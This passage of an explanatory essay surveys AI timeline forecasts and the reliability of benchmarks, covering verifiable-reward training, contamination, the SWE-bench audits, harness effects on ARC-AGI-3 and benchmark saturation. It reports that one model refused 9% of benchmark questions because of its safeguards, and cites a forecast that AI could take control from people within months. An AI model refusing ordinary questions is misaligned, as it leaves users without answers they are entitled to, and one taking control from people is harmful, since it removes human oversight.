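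### The newest forecasts

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts directly on METR's horizons. It uses them to estimate how much effective computing power it would take to reach an automated coder, the milestone at which a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 as its typical date. By spring, one of the group's forecasters had moved to mid-2028, and a mid-year update made the group's timelines "slightly shorter" again.

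*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how AI Futures, Patel and others moved their forecasts to earlier dates again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with AI Futures, whose estimate must therefore be higher. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks that AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Most of these people were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

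Broader groups give later dates, mostly for more demanding events:

| Who | When asked | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
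| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

All the forecasts in the table predate METR's report, and the AI Impacts survey predates even o1. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

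Much of the spread comes from definitions, several of which contain an assumption about generalisation. Metaculus's weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a few tests on a computer. The stronger one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so the four years between the two forecasts partly reflect a guess about how long ability with text will take to carry over to physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a model with one persistent weakness would fail.

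The AI Impacts answers are the strangest. Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though an occupation consists of tasks. The wording of the questions must explain some of this gap, but the researchers may also believe that a job is more than its separate tasks, which is close to Patel's complaint that models can't learn on the job.

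The sharpest disagreement is between people who expect an automated AI researcher in a year or two and those who expect AGI around 2050. They disagree largely about whether skill at long, checkable programming tasks will extend to judgement, either directly or because AI speeds up the research needed to achieve this. Cotra's question about horizon length was an early version of this question, and success at longer programming tasks can't settle it alone. Even if everyone agreed about generalisation, they would still disagree about how long companies can keep multiplying their spending on computing power, which depends on chips, electricity and investors, and about how quickly employers will adopt AI, which depends on much besides what the models can do.

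## 2023 to 2026: training on the kinds of task that are tested

The way models acquire skill at checkable programming tasks partly determines how far that skill carries over to other work. OpenAI tested GPT-3 straight after pretraining. Models that researchers test zero-shot today have usually also been through instruction tuning (the method behind FLAN and T0) and reinforcement learning on many tasks whose answers a program can check. The prompt still contains no solved examples, but the model may have practised on thousands of similar problems.

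### Learning from answers that a program can check

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" had become the major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). A reward is verifiable if a program can calculate it without relying on anyone's opinion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts scoring an explanation of opportunity cost, which requires judging how clear and helpful it is, with adding up the prime numbers below 20, where a program can check that the answer is 77.

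Training on the prime-number question goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight.
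4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in above-average attempts become more probable and the steps in below-average ones less probable.
5. It moves on to the next problem.

In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, the size of the push depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. For programming tasks, the software runs tests on the model's code instead of comparing numbers.

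An attempt can involve hundreds of thousands of actions or reasoning steps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, described the usual procedure in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution, and the score then applies to every action that led to it. A silly step that happened to come before a right answer gets the same credit as a clever one. These errors mostly average out over many attempts, but running that many attempts takes a lot of computing power.

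This training has something in common with the fine-tuning that turned BERT into a sentiment classifier:

| | Fine-tuning BERT for sentiment | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Reviews with correct labels | Problems and a way to check the answers |
| What the model learns from | The correct label | The score of its own attempts |
| Tasks per model | One | Many |
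| What the model produces | "Positive" or "negative" | Text, including its reasoning, and often actions on a computer |

Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. According to Karpathy, models trained this way learn on their own to break a problem into smaller calculations. A single copy of the model can also be trained on mathematics and programming and still answer questions about history.

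But developers again choose tasks in advance and train models to perform better on them. People could reasonably assume that nobody had prepared GPT-3 for a particular benchmark, but that assumption is much less safe for current models.

### Copied questions and familiar tasks

Training a model on a type of task is different from contaminating it with a benchmark's own questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) shows one way developers separate the two. Its training set contains 1,535 tasks in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The researchers compared each task with 3,251 test problems, including problems from three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same type of work. They looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

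This is a careful check for copied questions, but a training task can pass it and still give the model practice at the kind of work that Terminal-Bench measures. Such test-task training breaks no rule, and it is useful to anyone who wants help in a terminal. However, it makes a good score on Terminal-Bench weaker evidence of how well the model does work the developers did not have in mind.

Before reinforcement learning became a standard stage of training, researchers had begun to test how unfamiliar the "unseen" tasks really were. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested models from the GPT-3 series and several open models on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected, because a dataset can't be in training data collected before its release. After adjusting for dataset difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly better on the earlier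 datasets. They also found further signs of exposure by searching training data and by getting models to reproduce examples of the tasks.

On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. This counts against the few-shot learning that had made GPT-3 famous, but small test sets can hide a real gain, and classification was never GPT-3's strength. Exposure to tasks during training also does not easily explain its improvement on made-up word puzzles. For ordinary classification datasets, though, Li and Flanigan give good reason to think that much of the early zero-shot performance came from such exposure.

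A recent release date is also only a partial safeguard. Rogers and Luccioni note that a new question may be nearly the same as an old one. They cite a finding that about 30% of test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with a language model's training data. They add that thousands of researchers had typed their trickiest test cases into GPT-3's online service, and that until spring 2023 OpenAI could by default use such material for training.

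Udandarao and colleagues measured exposure directly for models that work with images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often concepts appeared in collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million, and compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP-type models on 17 classification datasets. Accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples of a concept is multiplied by a constant factor. For instance, if a tenfold increase added 10 points, going from a thousand images of a concept to a million would add 30.

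This relationship may arise partly because rare things, such as particular types of aircraft, are also harder to tell apart. Even so, the relationship doesn't fit well with the idea that these models recognise things they have hardly seen.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead gave all of the models the same extra training and compared them again, because they assumed that nobody could find out what each model had already trained on.

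They used 56 base models, meaning models without a separate stage of instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention putting instructions into the pretraining data, rewriting text as questions and answers, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power, the researchers fitted this formula:

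*A* = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

*A* is a model's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the level at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. These are the differences between newer and older models, in percentage points:

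| Benchmark | As usually tested | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The lead had practically gone. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some went from guessing to well above it.

Memorised test questions could also have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC, which contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Researchers usually score both by the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3. In that format, newer and older models differed by about one point or less. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D and had the models choose a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so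 memorising them should have helped in both. The researchers also made the reverse change to MMLU, and most of the newer models' lead disappeared once the options were no longer listed.

So much of the apparent progress on MMLU, usually described as a test of knowledge, was progress at answering multiple-choice questions. GSM8K has no answer options, so the familiar task there was presumably the word problem itself.

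The result also suggests that some abilities appeared suddenly because small models had the knowledge but couldn't handle the test format. Without extra training, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, and their accuracy rose much more smoothly with computing power. Schaeffer and his co-authors had suggested giving partial credit, but this did not remove the jump on MMLU.

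Newer models were still an improvement. The comparison holds computing power constant, and the newer models had often used more of it. They were also cheaper to run for their level of performance. Llama 3, a Meta model, closely matched the previous version in these tests with about a ninth as many parameters. Once all the models had been trained on the kinds of task tested, pretraining computation accounted for more than 95% of the variation in their scores on both benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the models have a general ability beyond what that training gave them, at least within these two kinds of test.

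### A newer test, on reasoning models

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the same idea to models with extra training in mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on ready-made solutions was an unreliable way to give these models practice, because scores on one set of competition problems varied by more than 16% depending on which solutions were used.

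They therefore trained the models briefly with reinforcement learning, in two stages. They first trained each model on one problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. If a model answers 12 in five of eight attempts, those five attempts are rewarded whether or not 12 is right.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and versions of it that other teams had trained further. In published results for the 7-billion-parameter models, the further-trained versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After the short course, the gap nearly disappeared, and the original scored higher than several of the further-trained versions. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead. DeepSeek had trained it on solutions written by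 a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this taught it something the short course did not.

Because practising on the test questions could amount to cheating even without the answers, the researchers let models practise on half of the problems and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. A more serious problem is that the short course is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the original model may have learned some reasoning from it as well as the format. But one solved problem was enough to start the process, which suggests that most of the ability was already there. The 27-point gap also comes from scores published by different teams, so some of it could reflect differences in how they ran their tests.

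These are small models from a family already specialised in mathematics. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models because their owners don't release the parameters. For those models, the best-documented evidence comes from a programming benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, turns real software repairs into test problems. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python, where a user reported a fault and a programmer fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes all of the hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's repair, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

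OpenAI found that many of these problems were unfair. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted their scores on it with nearly every major release, and OpenAI used it to help decide whether its models were becoming dangerous.

By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had moved from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

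- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered things the description had not asked for. One original repair had fixed three faults, and the description mentioned only the last of them.
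- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

This comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer could score at most about 84%, which is very close to the score at which progress had slowed.

Some models still solved problems that the audit had judged nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added in about version 4.1 of Django, the software the problem concerned. The model had evidently learned this from Django's public release notes.

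To look for more of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a description and its solution from little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed parts of them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

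There is therefore good evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions, but it is less clear how much this raised their scores. If memory explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes, it would account for 6 points of its score. The true effect could be smaller, because some of those successes may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory could also have helped on easier problems.

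The two faults also made each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task never states, good programmers fail it while a model that has seen the answer passes. Near the top of the scale, higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

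### The replacement

The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A similar audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Since people reviewed only the flagged tasks, there could be more broken tasks among the other 445.

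As before, the faults included overly strict tests and incomplete instructions. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark had faults that should make it harder for a correct solution to pass. If all of these tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 76%, but the best score was 80.3%. Some models must have met requirements that the instructions left out, either by guessing what programmers usually do or by having seen the code.

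OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It attributes many of the faults to the origin of the tasks. The programmers who wrote the original tests, often after a long discussion with colleagues, wanted to check one particular repair and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

A rise from 23% to 80% probably still reflects a large improvement in programming, since faulty tests alone cannot easily produce such a large increase. But a forecaster who fitted a curve to the scores would be extrapolating a mixture of better programming, more practice at this type of task, and an unknown amount of memorization.

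### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever was puzzled that the models of 2025 did very well on difficult tests while their economic effect was far behind, and he thinks training of this kind explains it. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user complains, the model brings back the first.

Part of his explanation is that developers pretrain on all the text they can get but have to choose which tasks to build for reinforcement learning. From what he hears, every company has teams producing new tasks. Those teams want the next release to score well, so they take ideas from the benchmarks, perhaps without quite meaning to. The other part is his claim that models generalise much worse than people do.

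Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so. Patel wonders whether pretraining might be another 10,000 hours of practice that models get without extra effort. Sutskever replies that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data.

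Karpathy makes a related argument in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so almost any benchmark is also a task with a checkable reward, and developers can immediately train on problems like those in the benchmark. He thinks they inevitably do, and says he has lost trust in benchmarks as a result.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that the need for so much separate training suggests models lack the core of what makes people good learners. A person can learn to operate an existing robot by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware must already be good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

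Neither Sutskever nor Karpathy gives measurements, and Sutskever's account of what companies do is partly hearsay. The experiments with equal practice support them on one point by showing that preparing for a type of task can produce a large lead on a benchmark with little difference in underlying ability. The experiments provide less evidence on the more important question of whether a model that practises competitive programming becomes a better programmer in general.

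### Yao's recipe

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, a co-creator of SWE-bench who was then a researcher at OpenAI, was much more optimistic. He wrote that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes".

Yao writes that for decades, reinforcement learning researchers concentrated on the learning algorithm and trained each program from scratch. OpenAI then tried to turn games, websites and other software into practice environments. It had great success with the video game Dota and with a robotic hand, but skill in one setting did not transfer to another. In 2019 Yao built a program on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to get better at one game and was no better at the next.

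He came to think that two things had been missing: a large amount of general knowledge, which pretraining on text supplies, and letting the model think in words before it acts. A player who reasons that a dungeon is dangerous, and that a weapon would therefore be useful, can do the same in any game with dungeons, whereas learning to open chest 3 with key 1 teaches a player about only one game.

With these in place, Yao says, one recipe works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, controlling a computer with mouse and keyboard, and answering long questions. In his illustration, a researcher's new method for a particular task might improve results by 5%, while the next general reasoning model improves them by 30% without its developers targeting that task. People outside the companies can't check which tasks a model's developers were targeting.

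His claim has two parts. The first is that the recipe generalises, meaning that developers can apply the same procedure to one task after another, building a new set of practice problems each time. The second is that skill generalises, meaning that practice on some tasks improves performance on others that nobody built problems for. The growing list of things that models do well is strong evidence for the first part but much weaker evidence for the second, since companies may have trained on everything in the list. Sutskever could accept the first part and still say that models learn like his first student.

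There is some controlled evidence that skills transfer slightly beyond the tasks used in training. Researchers taught models invented functions for changing strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train them on combinations, such as applying one function to the result of another. The models learned to handle combinations they had not practised, including more difficult ones. Because they already knew the separate functions, this is evidence that models can combine familiar parts in new ways, but only weak evidence about tasks with unfamiliar parts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to be unfamiliar, is a more demanding test.

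Yao also agrees with Sutskever that benchmark scores have risen far more than economic effects. He calls this the "utility problem", but blames the way researchers set up tests more than poor generalisation by the models. In most benchmarks a model works alone and starts each task afresh, while an engineer talks to other people and gets to know a codebase over months. On this view, better tests would lead developers to better models, because the recipe would work on those tests too.

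### Extending a trend to tasks nobody trained on

Suppose the length of programming task a model can complete doubles every four months, and someone wants to predict progress on a kind of task that no company trains for. If the gains carry over fully, the length should double every four months there too, and increase 64-fold in two years. If only a quarter of the doublings carry over, it will increase about 2.8-fold. These fractions are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real one. The forecast depends more on that fraction than on whether the doubling time is four months or five.

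If Yao is right only about the recipe, progress on a task may stay slow until a company decides the task is worth training for, and then jump. Scores on MATH followed roughly this pattern in 2022, when Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text. In that case, rather than extend past scores, a forecaster would do better to ask whether a program can check the results, how much the task is worth to a company, and whether anyone has started building practice problems.

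The disagreement might therefore matter less than it seems for tasks that a program can check, because companies can train models on almost any such task they care about. It matters most for work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction or managing people. Sutskever's view implies that rising scores in mathematics and programming are poor evidence of progress in such work, whereas a stronger version of Yao's view implies that they are good evidence that progress will follow after some delay.

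Companies could help settle this by leaving a whole type of task out of training, as the FLAN researchers did, and measuring how much the model improves at it anyway. The version they tested would lose some performance, and repeating the test for many types of task at the scale of a leading model would be expensive. But only the companies know which tasks their models were trained on.

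## 2022 to 2026: testing a model built for no particular task

Even someone who knew every task in a model's training could not work out from that list what else the model can do. This rarely matters for a single-task model, since a program that sorts film reviews needs testing only on film reviews. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that people might give a general model, so testers can't sample them at random. They choose some, usually ones that are easy to score, and guess how the model will do on the rest.

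A test can therefore miss an ability because nobody thought to include the task, or because of how the testers asked the model to do it. Researchers first tried to cover more tasks.

### More subjects and more measures

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, the exam benchmark used in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, in 2020. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from practice exams and similar sources. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt usually contains five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the one the model has to answer. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own subjects.

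GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, but its scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing gives. If every question counts equally, the average also depends on how many questions each subject has. Professional law has about 1,500 of the 14,000 test questions, so a ten-point gain in law raises the average as much as ten-point gains in fifteen of the smallest subjects.

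MMLU covers many subjects but only one kind of task and one measure, accuracy. In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford tried to be more systematic with HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. They listed the kinds of task, text and language that a test could cover before choosing which to include, so that readers could see what was missing. They called each combination, such as answering questions about English Wikipedia passages, a "scenario". HELM had 16 core scenarios and 26 more for particular skills and risks, and the researchers ran 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 18% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had not been tested on any of the same ones. HELM raised the average to 96%.

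For the core scenarios, the researchers used seven measures wherever they could:

- accuracy
- calibration, meaning whether answers the model gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time
- robustness to small changes in the wording, such as typing errors
- fairness across groups of people and dialects
- bias
- toxic language
- efficiency

A model that did well on one of these measures often did worse on another. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, was among the three most accurate on a set of questions about stories, scoring 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text and counted the worst result. More accurate models were better calibrated on one set of science questions but worse on a test of common sense.

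HELM's headline figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over scenarios. It ignores the size of each win. Suppose a model beats a rival by one point in nine scenarios and loses by 50 points in the tenth. It wins 90% of the comparisons, although its average score is about four points lower and the rival is the better choice for anyone who needs the tenth task. Liang and colleagues also published the results for each scenario, which is the best remedy, but people mostly quote the win rate.

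### One model, several scores

The HELM team prompted every model in the same way to keep its comparisons fair, with five solved examples where possible. They also tried other prompt formats on a few scenarios. OPT, an open model from Meta, got 79.1% on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, when the researchers scored each possible ending in a separate prompt. It got 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed the endings together and asked for a letter.

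Elicitation is the usual word for the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. The classic demonstration, from 2022, used GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google put eight solved problems in the prompt, as earlier researchers had done, but also wrote out the reasoning for each. If a problem asked how many rolls a baker has left after making 4 trays of 12 and selling 31, an ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 17. Theirs would include the steps: 4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls, and 48 − 31 = 17. With these examples in the prompt, the model wrote out its own reasoning for a new problem. The technique became known as chain-of-thought prompting.

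| How the researchers used Google's PaLM | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 17.9% |
| Examples with the reasoning written out | 56.9% |
| The same, taking the most common of 40 answers | 74.4% |

The model's parameters were the same in every row. Another team raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% without giving it any examples, just by adding "Let's think step by step" before its answer.

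A score depends on the model, how it is used and how much computing it is given. PaLM's 74.4% required writing 40 solutions, which takes 40 times as much computing as writing one, and a later method might have done better still, so even that score shouldn't be taken as the model's true ability. Someone who looked only at the 17.9% in 2022 would have badly underestimated what PaLM could already do.

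### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

By 2026 the wording of the prompt mattered less than the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, manages its memory and passes on its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, shows how large the difference was. The model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed moves, but no explanation of the rules or the aim, so it has to experiment.

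ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the score compares the number of moves the model needs on each level with the median among testers who completed that level. To get 100%, a model has to complete every level in no more than the median number of moves. Although people can solve all of the games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

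In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

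| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI had already explained most of this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result,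 but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a higher score for Sol, 95.35%, with a third harness. It makes the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. I would discount the figure somewhat because ARC Prize hasn't verified it, the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result, and anyone can study the public games while building a harness. Still, Sol's reported scores on the same games are 13%, 38% and 95%, depending on the harness.

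The two official harnesses suit different forecasting questions. The Standard harness is the right one for tracking how fast models are improving. The best score on it rose from about 0.5% in March to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, reached 79% in November. The Provider Adapter score is the right one for judging whether an AI system available today learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, and it shows that one does for games of this kind.

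Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

Even the Standard trend reflects more than puzzle-solving skill, because a model that writes better notes will score higher on this harness without getting any better at the games. ARC Prize regards this as part of the test because it believes a future AGI should manage under these conditions, which is reasonable for a benchmark about AGI. The choice of harness also affects which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 16 points on the Standard harness but trails it slightly on the other, where both are so close to 100% that the order means little.

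### How long a hard test lasts

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. A model scored above GLUE's human baseline about 15 months after the benchmark's publication. Recent benchmarks are much harder, but some have become saturated at least as quickly.

| Benchmark | Published | Best score around launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
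| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (March 2023) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 53% (mid-2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | About 0.5% | 79% (November 2026) |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 contains its hardest, research-level problems. The two scores in the table come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain why the best model at first solved only about one in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the September score to 98%. Astra then solved the one remaining problem no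 AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists in about a hundred fields. Early scores were under 10% partly because the organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Some of the later rise would therefore have happened with any model reasonably different from the ones used in the selection. It is also unclear how high a fully accurate model would score, because some of the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

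*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 53%, refused to answer 9% of the questions because of its safeguards. If all of those refusals counted as wrong, it was right on about 58% of the questions it answered. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers passed the refused questions to an older Claude model and accepted its answers, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures.

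In May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argued that the familiar recipe for a reasoning benchmark was obsolete. The recipe was to write text-only questions with answers that are easy to grade, which human experts can solve within several hours. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had lasted unusually well this way but was now saturated. The essay proposes giving up at least one of four things:

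- **Text only.** Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40%, while people seem to need well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** Examples are a long run of card games, in which a player ought to improve with practice, or writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use.
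- **Easy grading.** Testers could enter AI work where people already judge each other, such as law reviews and short-story contests. The judges of the 2025 mathematical olympiad graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the students'.
- **Tasks that experts can do.** Some mathematical problems have defeated everyone so far, although a program could check a solution.

All of these take more time or money than a set of exam questions, and they may not stay difficult for long. The essay lists ARC-AGI among the visual benchmarks where models still had room to improve, and four months later Astra had nearly finished ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. I find the suggestion about grading the most promising because it changes what kind of work people can test. Harder puzzles don't do this, and developers could soon train on any that a program can check.

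### Tests made from paid work

Some researchers have started from jobs that people pay for. Three such benchmarks appeared within a few months of each other, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them in February:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects |
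| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real past projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office files | Text | Video, audio, 3D models, designs |
| Judge | Experts, comparing with a person's work | An AI with a checklist | Experts, comparing with a person's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval, made by OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measure nearly the same thing, which is how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. In the same month, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The two results gave very different pictures of how much office work AI could do.

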